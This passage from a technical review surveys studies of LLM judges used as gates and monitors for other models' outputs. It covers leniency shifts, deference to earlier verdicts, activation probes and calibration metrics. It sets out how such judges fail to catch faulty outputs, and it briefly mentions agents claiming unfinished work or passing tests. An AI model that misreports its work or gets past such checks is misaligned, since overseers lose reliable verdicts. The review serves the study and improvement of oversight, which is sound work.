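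Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that in some conditions a judge that has just found a fault is more lenient with the next item, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. They asked three open-weight models to check step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Before each solution, the conversation contained an exchange in which the same model had checked and then corrected a different solution. For comparison, they used an exchange of the same length that was unrelated to checking.

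After the check and repair, the rate at which judges wrongly rejected correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. For Ministral 3 14B, the drop was larger when the earlier check was of a faulty solution, which a drift towards the previous verdict can't explain. No single part of the exchange accounted for the effect in all three models.

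The main change was in the threshold. D-prime did not detectably improve, although the study was less able to detect a change in it than in the threshold. With the main prompt wording, the three models' rates of wrong rejection were 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points lower than with no earlier exchange, and the share of faulty solutions they caught was 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points lower. At the rates for the middle model, Qwen3.6-35B, a batch of 1,000 outputs with 75 invalid ones would have about 32 fewer wrong rejections and one more false pass.

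Greater leniency helped here because the judges had been too strict. One of the researchers reviewed 50 of Ministral's wrong rejections and found no good reason for 41 of them. The benefit may not carry over to other judges. With reasoning turned on, the two Qwen models made far fewer wrong rejections even before the repair. The repair still moved their threshold, but balanced accuracy no longer improved. Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers had excluded because its verdicts barely responded to changes in framing, became slightly stricter after the repair. The direction of the change is hard to predict, so a team that adds a repair step to the judge's conversation should measure both error rates again.

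Starting a fresh conversation removes this history but doesn't guarantee better reviews. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 seeded errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found. A review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation with the first review visible. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh one. The paper's first version claimed that the fresh review was clearly better than the single review, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. The study supports hiding an earlier review more than it supports moving every review into a new conversation.

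### Whether to hide earlier verdicts

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of making Sonnet less deferential without hiding the cue. The last column of the table shows how each method would affect a judge that is right on 750 of 1,000 outputs if a cue contradicted every verdict.

| Safeguard | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −60 |
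| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | −8 |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | −73 |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% | −28 |
| A second pass that reviews rejections | 16% | 29% | −48 |

The one-sentence instruction worked best and added almost no overhead, but it removed more than half of the helpful flips. Requiring evidence made the net result worse because it prevented few harmful flips and many helpful ones. The absolute rates are uncertain, because counts elsewhere in the paper give 11% and 33% for Sonnet without a safeguard. The results are probably optimistic, since the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of cue it had to counter. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to disregard the earlier score on one combination of model and task, and it did not reduce the score's overall effect.

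Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier verdicts altogether, because some of the corrections they prompt are worth keeping. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list, but the web page was blocked. Without a cue, the judge accepted the claim. After a cue that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, which didn't list the film. About a third of the corrections involved a new check like this. In the others, the judge either reinterpreted existing evidence or deferred to a cue that happened to be right.

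Whether showing the judge an earlier verdict is worthwhile depends on how good the reviewer is and what the judge is for. Assuming the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and the judge reacts to a contradicting verdict as Opus did in the experiment, seeing the verdicts would raise the judge's accuracy if the reviewer was right more than about two-thirds of the time. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy would rise from 76% to 87%. That is still lower than the reviewer's own accuracy, so a team that wanted only the most accurate single verdict would do better to use the reviewer's alone.

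The judge is more useful as a check on the reviewer, and showing it the reviewer's verdict weakens that check. Among 1,000 outputs, this reviewer makes 100 mistakes. A blinded judge would contradict 76 of them, while a judge shown the verdicts would contradict only 47. But the blinded judge would also contradict 213 of the reviewer's 900 correct verdicts, compared with 75 for the informed judge. If a person has to settle every disagreement, blinding raises the number of cases from 122 to 289. The extra work seems reasonable where false passes have serious consequences.

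Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, compare automated judging to clinical trials, in which the people who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment. They had six judges rate the same answers with and without the comments of other agents who had discussed the question. Seeing the comments changed the ratings in opposite directions for different judges, so a team can't correct for the influence with a single adjustment. They recommend comparing the two sets of ratings and reporting each judge's results separately.

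A team can get some of both benefits by recording a blind verdict before showing the judge anything from earlier reviewers. It can then give the judge the reviewers' specific concerns as things to check, without their conclusions, and accept a changed verdict only if the judge has found new evidence. Requests to check moved Sonnet much less than assertions did, which supports this approach. None of these studies tested the full procedure, though, and it might also prevent some helpful changes of verdict.

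Hiding an earlier opinion from the judge is harder when that opinion is part of the work. A developer can easily remove a score or a reviewer's comment, but an agent's claim that its tests passed may be mixed with the commands and results that the judge needs. Since the agent's reasoning did not help Ghafouri's judges overall, a reasonable default is to give the judge the record of what happened without the agent's summary, unless the summary is part of the output under review.

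## What the judge's internal activations show

When a judge passes a faulty output, its verdict doesn't show whether it lacked evidence of the fault or had that evidence and passed the output anyway. A team that runs the judge on its own machines can look for the evidence in the model's internal activations.

### Margins and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. The last layer's activations give every possible next token a score, and the model usually writes the token with the highest one. For a judge that answers YES or NO:

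margin = score of YES − score of NO

The judge outputs YES if the margin is above zero and NO if it is below. The margin measures the judge's evidence, but the verdict keeps only the margin's sign, so margins of 0.1 and 10 both produce a YES.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses a weighted sum of the judge's activations to predict whether the output is valid. The activations can come from earlier layers too. Researchers fit the weights on labelled outputs and leave the judge unchanged.

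A probe has so many weights that it can easily fit chance patterns. Researchers therefore test it on outputs it wasn't trained on, preferably of a different kind, and retrain it with shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. They also have to check whether it merely detects something visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write logical conclusions and found that ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model did (AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, against 0.82 to 0.84). The incorrect conclusions were often just fragments.

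### A judge with a misplaced threshold

Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic questions, but its margin still provided information that the verdict did not. The questions used 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subjects. The researchers trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the margin. Results that good occurred in no more than one in a thousand trials with shuffled labels.

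The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even to the conclusions with the lowest margins. Subtracting one fitted number from every margin, which is equivalent to raising the threshold for YES, increased its accuracy to 81%. No other threshold could do much better, because at the margin's d-prime of 1.72, the best threshold is right about 80% of the time when half the conclusions are invalid and the margins for valid and invalid conclusions are equally spread. Further improvement requires margins that better separate valid from invalid conclusions. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy rose to 90%.

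Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted number. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUC barely changed. This suggests that they mainly corrected the threshold and did not teach the model much logic. A team can also try this fix without access to the margin.

The fitted number depends on the prompt. When the researchers reused it with other wordings of the question, accuracy was 77% to 83% for wordings with a similar average margin and 63% to 75% for those whose average margin differed by two standard deviations. Across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was close to chance, even when the models' margins separated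 the conclusions well.

Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81%, without any labels, but only because exactly half the conclusions were invalid. In the 1,000-output example, a median threshold would reject 500 outputs, at least 425 of them valid. If a team knew what share of the outputs was invalid, it could instead set the threshold to reject that share.

Some of the evidence in the activations had little to do with logic. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, which are needed to judge whether a conclusion follows, probably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded odd. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped. In those cases, the probe's AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. The model did have evidence about validity, but less than the overall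 AUC of 0.96 suggests.

This model leaned towards YES before any preference training. Its base version, which developers save before training a model to follow instructions, answered YES almost every time, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4-billion-parameter base model had almost no lean and was right 91% of the time. So a judge can have a lenient threshold before anyone trains it on human preferences or another model's verdicts. The base models received their prompts in a different format, so the comparison doesn't show whether later training made the small model's lean worse.

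### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues propose three diagnoses for a judge whose verdicts are no better than guessing. Comparing the margin with a probe tells them apart.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: the evidence reaches the margin, but the threshold is in the wrong place | High AUC | High AUC | A fitted threshold or worked examples |
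| Concealed: the activations contain evidence that the margin doesn't reflect | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Reading the activations |
| Absent: the probe finds no evidence either | AUC near 0.5 | AUC near 0.5 | Better information, a tool or a stronger model |

Real judges can fall between these cases. On the logic questions, the small model was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealed evidence, since the probe's AUC was 0.08 higher than the margin's. The difference was only about 0.01 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These differences may overstate the amount of concealed evidence, because the probe, unlike the margin, was trained on labelled examples of the task.

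The puzzle about an ant on a grid tested whether the method would find evidence that wasn't there. Each wrong final position was the correct one for another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not reveal whether an answer was correct, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.5. On paths of four to six moves, neither the margin nor the probe did much better than guessing, so the diagnosis there is that the evidence is absent.

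On paths of two or three moves, the small model still answered YES every time, but its margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe had an AUC of 0.70. Its activations contained some information about the ant's position, and part of that did not reach the margin. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher margin AUC on the puzzles, 0.80, and fitting its threshold raised accuracy from 53% to 71%. Evidence that is absent from one model may therefore be present in a slightly larger one. A model may also contain evidence that a linear probe misses, and a more complex classifier might find it.

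Two other failures don't fit the table. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't, its margin AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model could separate the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters, which no threshold can correct. The 8-billion-parameter model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 answers, which reduced its accuracy to 85%, although its margins favored the right answer 94% of the time. Both problems are easy to mistake for poor judgement, and a team can avoid them by using plain answer words and checking for unusable replies.

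### Judges that prefer the worse answer

Logic puzzles have exact labels, but most judges assess ordinary writing, where people supply the labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part consists of pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges had to choose the better answer in each pair instead of passing or failing a single answer. Averaged over both orders of each pair, their choices matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A probe on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

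Much of that difference could come from length, since choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. The 68.6% is the better estimate of what the activations contain beyond surface cues, although other cues could still contribute.

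Results on the other benchmarks also depended heavily on length. The table shows five of the eight.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdicts, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68% | 91% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 46% | 85% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 55% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58% | 56% |

Across all eight benchmarks, the better a classifier using length alone predicted the human label, the more a probe improved on the judge's verdict (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest testing the length classifier first and using a probe only if that classifier is right at least about 75% of the time. But some of the correlation would appear even if the judges' activations encoded only length, because a probe will learn to use length wherever it predicts the labels. On JudgeBench, where length barely predicted the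 label, the probe did not improve on the verdict.

### Why the gain vanished on rubric tasks

The gain also disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to what a gate does. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of human ratings in Indian languages. They argue that a judge scoring a single answer can't favour the longer or the first of two, so a probe has less error to correct.

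Mukherjee and Sitaram's figures allow another explanation. The judges' own scores had about zero correlation with the human scores on both sets, so the judges seem to have been unable to do the task. Neither the intermediate layers nor the probe did meaningfully better. By the diagnoses above, this looks like absent evidence, and we can infer little from it about judges that can do the task. Each set also had only 80 human scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge earlier work in which combining scores from several layers improved ratings of single answers.

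### Using a probe to flag likely errors

A probe gives a probability as well as a choice, so a system could send pairs with a probability near 50% to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked pairs by the confidence of a simpler version of their probe and measured accuracy as they set aside more of the least confident ones. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the score summarizing these measurements was 0.82 for the probe and 0.43 for the judges' own margins.

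Most of that difference seems to come from the probe's higher accuracy before any flagging. With no pairs set aside, the probe was right on 76% of them, compared with 46% for the verdicts. The scores behave like accuracy averaged over every possible number of pairs set aside, so flagging seems to have added about six points for the probe and taken away two or three for the margin. The judges' own margins were therefore a misleading guide to which verdicts to trust on this benchmark. On RewardBench 2, flagging added about eight points with the probe and six with the margin, so the margin was nearly as good at identifying the doubtful pairs.

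Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes directly on whether a judge's verdict was right. The probes' confidence was more accurate than the judges' stated confidence on the difficult JudgeBench, but was often too low on the easier RewardBench.

### A probe can repeat the judge's opinion

A probe trained on correct labels may still learn to predict the judge's verdicts rather than the correct answers. If a judge is right 90% of the time, a probe that copies its verdicts will also be right 90% of the time, so only cases where the judge is wrong can show which of the two the probe has learned.

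Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu compared wrong answers that a model confidently endorsed with correct answers that it confidently rejected. A probe that detects correctness should score the correct answers higher.

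Lu built a simple probe from the average difference between a model's activations on correct and wrong answers, then fitted it on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with an AUC for this reversed order of 0.57 to 0.87. The probe tracked the models' opinions even though its labels recorded only whether the answers were correct.

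A probe that repeats the judge's opinion would also approve the judge's false passes, and a team might mistake this for independent confirmation.

Lu's results don't show how often this happens, because the test used only confident judgements on questions that produced both correct and incorrect answers. The models were also assessing their own answers. Other probes have detected more than the model's opinion. The 4-billion-parameter model in Villuri and colleagues' study got 82 logic questions wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures was right on about 52 of them. The probe was also wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right, so the net gain was only 22 of 1,200. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, copying the judges would have produced worse results than guessing, so the probes had to learn something else.

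A probe is probably more likely to learn something other than the judge's opinion if its training data contains many of the judge's mistakes. At a minimum, a team should report the probe's results separately for outputs that the judge got wrong, because a probe that only copies the judge's opinion can still have high overall accuracy.

### What the judge contains and what it uses

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse:

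- The information can be decoded, meaning that a probe can predict the correct answer from the activations.
- Changing the activations changes the verdict.
- The judge used the information to reach its verdict.

Their probes support the decoding claim. To test whether activations affect the verdict, they edited the activations of 41 of the judges during runs. In one experiment, they replaced a layer's activations with those from a run in which the two answers had swapped places. This usually changed the verdict when the layer was at least 58% of the way through the model, whereas the verdict could typically be read directly only at about 91%. In another experiment, they switched off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This reduced the judges' position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%.

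Neither result shows that the judge used the information the probe found. Across 39 judges, how early an edit could change the verdict was unrelated to how much a probe improved on it. Removing the part of the activations that represented length eliminated the length bias, but the verdicts agreed with the human labels no better than before, so the judges had not started relying on better evidence.

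A judge reviewing a comment on a student's program might detect from the code that the suggested repair is wrong, but pass the comment because of a note that a teacher approved it. A probe could find the evidence against the repair in the judge's activations, and a large enough edit to them could change the verdict, even though the judge had based its original verdict on the note. To show that a judge uses the evidence, researchers would have to remove only that evidence and find that the verdicts no longer follow the quality of the comments.

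A probe can't prove genuine assessment by itself, because none of the studies here has shown that a judge uses the signal the probe reads. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used four judges' activations from before the verdict to predict whether swapping two answers would change the choice, but it does not claim that the judges used that signal. Showing whether a verdict follows the output's quality still requires tests that change the output. If a judge fails such a test, a probe can help the team decide whether to move the threshold or replace the judge.

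It is also unclear how separate judging is from other processes inside these models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a small set of components in the middle and later layers evaluates answers, and concluded that a judge's reliability also depends on how the result reaches the output token. These components were fairly separate from the rest of the model in most of the models studied, but in Gemma-3-12B they overlapped with the pathways for general knowledge, so an edit meant to change its judgement could also change its general knowledge.

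### When the work changes

A probe would be most useful to a gate if it still worked on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this with two open models that wrote programs and then judged them with a single word. Running the programs' tests showed which verdicts were right. The judges' balanced accuracy was only 57% to 74%, so there were many mistakes to predict.

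They compared an ordinary probe with one restricted to the part of the activations that controls the verdict. To find that part, they copied pieces of the activations from one run into another and learned which six directions made the second run give the first run's verdict. The table shows each method's AUC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder-30B's verdict was right.

| Method | Same programming language | Different programming language | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench |
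|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the judge's answer | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the part that controls the verdict | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The restricted probe's performance dropped much less when the programming language changed. But it had no such advantage for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, and neither probe was better than guessing when the benchmark changed from programming puzzles to practical tasks. Some methods did better when it changed from practical tasks to programming puzzles, but none of them predicted verdict errors reliably across benchmarks for both models.

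The experiments on gpt-oss-20b also show that activations that can be used to control a verdict can be poor predictors of whether it is right. In some layers, Campos and colleagues could make the model give the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of trials, but a probe on the same part of the activations predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58.

Probes that predicted whether the program itself worked transferred better between benchmarks, but largely because they detected problem difficulty. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the activations before the model had written any code had an AUC of 0.89, as good as one that read them while the model judged the finished program. When the researchers compared programs for the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.64. A score based only on the problem is the same for a correct program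 and a faulty one, so it doesn't assess the program. It could still help a team decide which problems deserve more testing.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes also transferred poorly across benchmarks. They held out each of their eight benchmarks in turn and trained a probe on the other seven. The probe beat the judges' verdicts on only one of the held-out benchmarks. A team using a probe in a gate therefore needs labelled outputs from the work the gate will handle, and has to recheck the probe when that work changes.

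It also needs a judge whose activations it can read. Providers of closed models generally don't offer that access, although some report token probabilities, which a team can use to calculate the margin for a one-word verdict. All the main results here come from open models, many of them small. Villuri and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters, and Lu tested none above 14 billion. The main tests in both of those studies, and in the work on code, asked for a verdict without written reasoning. That matters because reasoning can supply new evidence as well as move the threshold. On a sample of programs, medium-length reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's balanced accuracy from 62% to 68% and typically used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

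## Testing a judge's confidence

Most teams can't read a judge's activations, but they can usually get a figure for its confidence in a verdict. A gate could release comments that the judge passes with at least 95% confidence and send the rest to a teacher. This rule works if verdicts given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time (calibration) and if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. A judge can have either property without the other.

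### Where a confidence figure comes from

A team can measure a judge's confidence by asking it to state a percentage, reading the probability it assigned to the verdict token, or running it several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures aren't interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse. The team therefore has to report which measure it tested.

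A judge generates its confidence percentage like any other text, so the number may reflect a habit of wording more than the evidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

The probability of the verdict token measures how strongly the model favoured that word when writing it. For a judge that answers YES or NO, it is the sigmoid of the margin between the two words, so a margin of 3 gives YES a probability of about 95%. A misplaced YES-NO threshold therefore distorts this probability too.

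The probability a judge gives its verdict token is even less useful when the judge writes an analysis first. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that GPT-4.1 mini then gave its verdict token a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases on three public benchmarks. This is probably because the analysis has already made the verdict predictable, whether or not the analysis is correct. The AUC for ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 on the three benchmarks for GPT-4.1 mini, and between 0.32 and 0.49 for three Qwen models. For some judges, then, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. The probability was more informative on seven of the researchers' company's own checks of generated text, where its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995.

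Qi and colleagues got better results by scoring the written analysis. Their method measures how many of the judge's reasoning steps agree with its verdict and how much of its quoted evidence appears in the source. A formula fitted on labelled examples combines these measures with simpler features such as length. The method's AUC was 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 on the same benchmarks, but only 0.46 on a check for overpromising, where there was less evidence to quote.

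Access to token probabilities is also shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them, Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

Agreement between repeated runs measures how stable a judge's verdict is. It can reveal mistakes that the judge makes at random, but not those it makes every time. If a judge passes a comment because it never works out what the suggested repair does, it may pass that comment in all ten runs and appear 100% confident.

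*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are in question answering. Students ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each of a set of difficult four-option science questions. On 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but was right slightly more often (52% of the time, against 48% for GPT-4.1).

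The students wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried it. So rewording the prompt between runs may not expose a repeated mistake either. These models are old and were answering questions, not judging outputs, but nothing about judging would prevent the same problem.

### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, a team sorts a judge's labelled verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average confidence. The judge is well calibrated in bins whose points lie on the diagonal and overconfident in bins whose points fall below it.

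Suppose a judge passes 200 comments with 95% stated confidence, and 160 of them are valid. Its accuracy is 80%, 15 points below its stated confidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because 160 out of 200 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 74% to 85%. If the team had labelled only 20 passes and found 16 valid, the range would be about 56% to 94%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps over all the bins:

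ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If the same judge gave 50 other verdicts with 70% confidence and 35 of them were right, that bin has no gap. The ECE is then 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0, or 12 points. The ECE depends on where the team sets the bin edges. It also doesn't show whether the judge was overconfident or underconfident overall, which the team can find by subtracting the overall accuracy from the average confidence.

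The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The judge stated 95% confidence in each of the 200 passes, and 160 were right, so its score is (160 × 0.05² + 40 × 0.95²) / 200, or 0.1825. If it had stated 80%, matching its accuracy, it would have scored 0.16. The difference between the two scores is the square of the 0.15 gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. On average, a judge gets its best Brier score by stating its true chance of being right.

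### A calibrated judge can assess nothing

Suppose that 92.5% of outputs are valid and a judge passes every output with 92.5% confidence. It is right 92.5% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. The judge is perfectly calibrated but doesn't assess the outputs, since it would give the same verdicts and confidence scores without reading them.

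The table compares it with the judge from the 1,000-output example, assuming that judge states 95% confidence in every verdict.

| Judge | Verdicts right | ECE | Brier score | AUC, valid against invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything at 92.5% confidence | 92.5% | 0 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| Example judge, always 95% confident | 90.7% | 4.3 points | 0.086 | 0.605 |

The judge that passes everything scores better than the example judge on accuracy, the ECE and the Brier score, and worse only on the AUC. A team therefore has to report both calibration and discrimination.

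It also has to report calibration separately for passes and rejections. The example judge states 95% confidence. Its passes are right 94% of the time, but its rejections are right only about a third of the time, 61 points below the stated confidence. This gap has little effect on the overall ECE because only 56 of the 1,000 verdicts are rejections. If the judge stated the true rate for each kind of verdict, its Brier score would fall to 0.065. That is only slightly better than the score for passing everything, because the judge's discrimination is weak.

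If a gate releases confident passes, it also matters whether the judge is less confident about the invalid outputs it passes than about the valid ones. An AUC calculated on the passes alone measures this. For both judges in the table it is 0.5, because each gives every pass the same confidence, so raising the required confidence could not remove the false passes without removing the valid ones too. Some researchers also use "calibration" for this ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) does, so "well calibrated" can mean either that a judge ranks answers well or that its confidence matches its accuracy.

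### Comparing a Brier score with a constant

A Brier score is easier to interpret next to the score a model would get by stating the same confidence every time. If a model has accuracy a and always states a confidence of a, its Brier score is a × (1 − a). To get a better score, the model must be more confident on right answers than on wrong ones.

We can apply this comparison to the results for 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions and stated a probability that each answer was correct. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. One volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with a minute for each.

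| Answers from | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 points | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 points | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points | 0.367 | 0.247 |

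Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Opus's confidence was more informative because it improved more on the score from stating the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence scored no better than writing 69% after every answer. Users would have been better off ignoring Flash-Lite's stated confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. That is a confusing comparison for an accurate model. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than the guesser, but it scores 0.25, which is worse.

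The benchmark may also understate how hard it is for a judge to give useful confidence ratings. A model can do well just by recognising the type of question, being confident about arithmetic and unsure about kiosks. A judge of student programs sees both valid and invalid comments on the same kind of task, so it has to be less confident about the invalid ones even when they look like valid ones.

### How overconfident judges are

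*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first appeared August 2025) tested the confidence of 14 judges. The judges chose the better answer in 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. The researchers compared the judges' stated confidence with their agreement over ten runs and, where available, with the probability of the verdict token.

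| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 14.4 | – |

All the calibration errors are large. Even the two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which were right on about 77% of the pairs, had an ECE of about 12 points for stated confidence. For four of the five judges in the table, agreement between runs was a worse guide than stated confidence. GPT-4.1's results suggest that its ten runs agreed almost every time, although it was wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement was the better guide, so a team can't assume that either measure is always better.

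Some of the errors may be inflated. Four of the 14 judges were right less than 45% of the time, and one was right only 20% of the time, although guessing between two answers gives 50%. That could happen if the scoring counted unusable replies as wrong, or if it required a judge to choose the same answer in both presentation orders while each confidence figure referred to a single choice.

Tian and colleagues also propose a measure called the TH-Score, which counts only verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%:

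TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Here accuracy is the share of those verdicts that were right, and percentage is their share of all verdicts. The score rises when a judge is often very confident and usually right. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts fell in these ranges and 83.5% of them were right, so the formula gives 15.1. The paper gives 7.55, and its other scores are also about half of what the formula gives. A team would need to recalculate them before comparing its own judge.

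The measure has a more serious problem when most outputs are valid. The judge that passes everything with 92.5% confidence gets a TH-Score of 53, out of a maximum of 65. A judge that assessed nothing would score about zero in the pairwise test, where guessing is right half the time. The TH-Score may therefore suit balanced pairs, but it is unsafe for a gate that receives mostly valid outputs.

Their remedy for overconfidence is a fused judge. Several models each choose an answer, state their confidence and explain their choice. Another model then reads these responses and the original answers, and gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B as that final model, accuracy was 86.3% and expected calibration error was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for majority voting. The fused judge overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12.

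Other models did much worse with the same material. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly on six pairs and wrongly on 112. Its accuracy was 49.7%, the same as when it judged alone, and its ECE was 44 points. The fused judge may also defer to other judges because it reads their verdicts. A team would have to test the specific model it plans to use, preferably on pairs it hasn't used to choose between candidates.

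### Newer judges and a warning about overconfidence

Hsiao tested ten judges on 2,700 items, asking each judge to decide whether a text was faithful to its source and to give its confidence from 0 to 100. Five of the judges were newer than any that Tian and colleagues used. With an ordinary scoring guide, the calibration error was between 8.0 and 17.7 points, measured with bins that each held the same number of items.

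Hsiao then told the judges that they had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations and asked them to argue for both verdicts before deciding. The table shows five of the ten.

| Judge | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | +0.6 |
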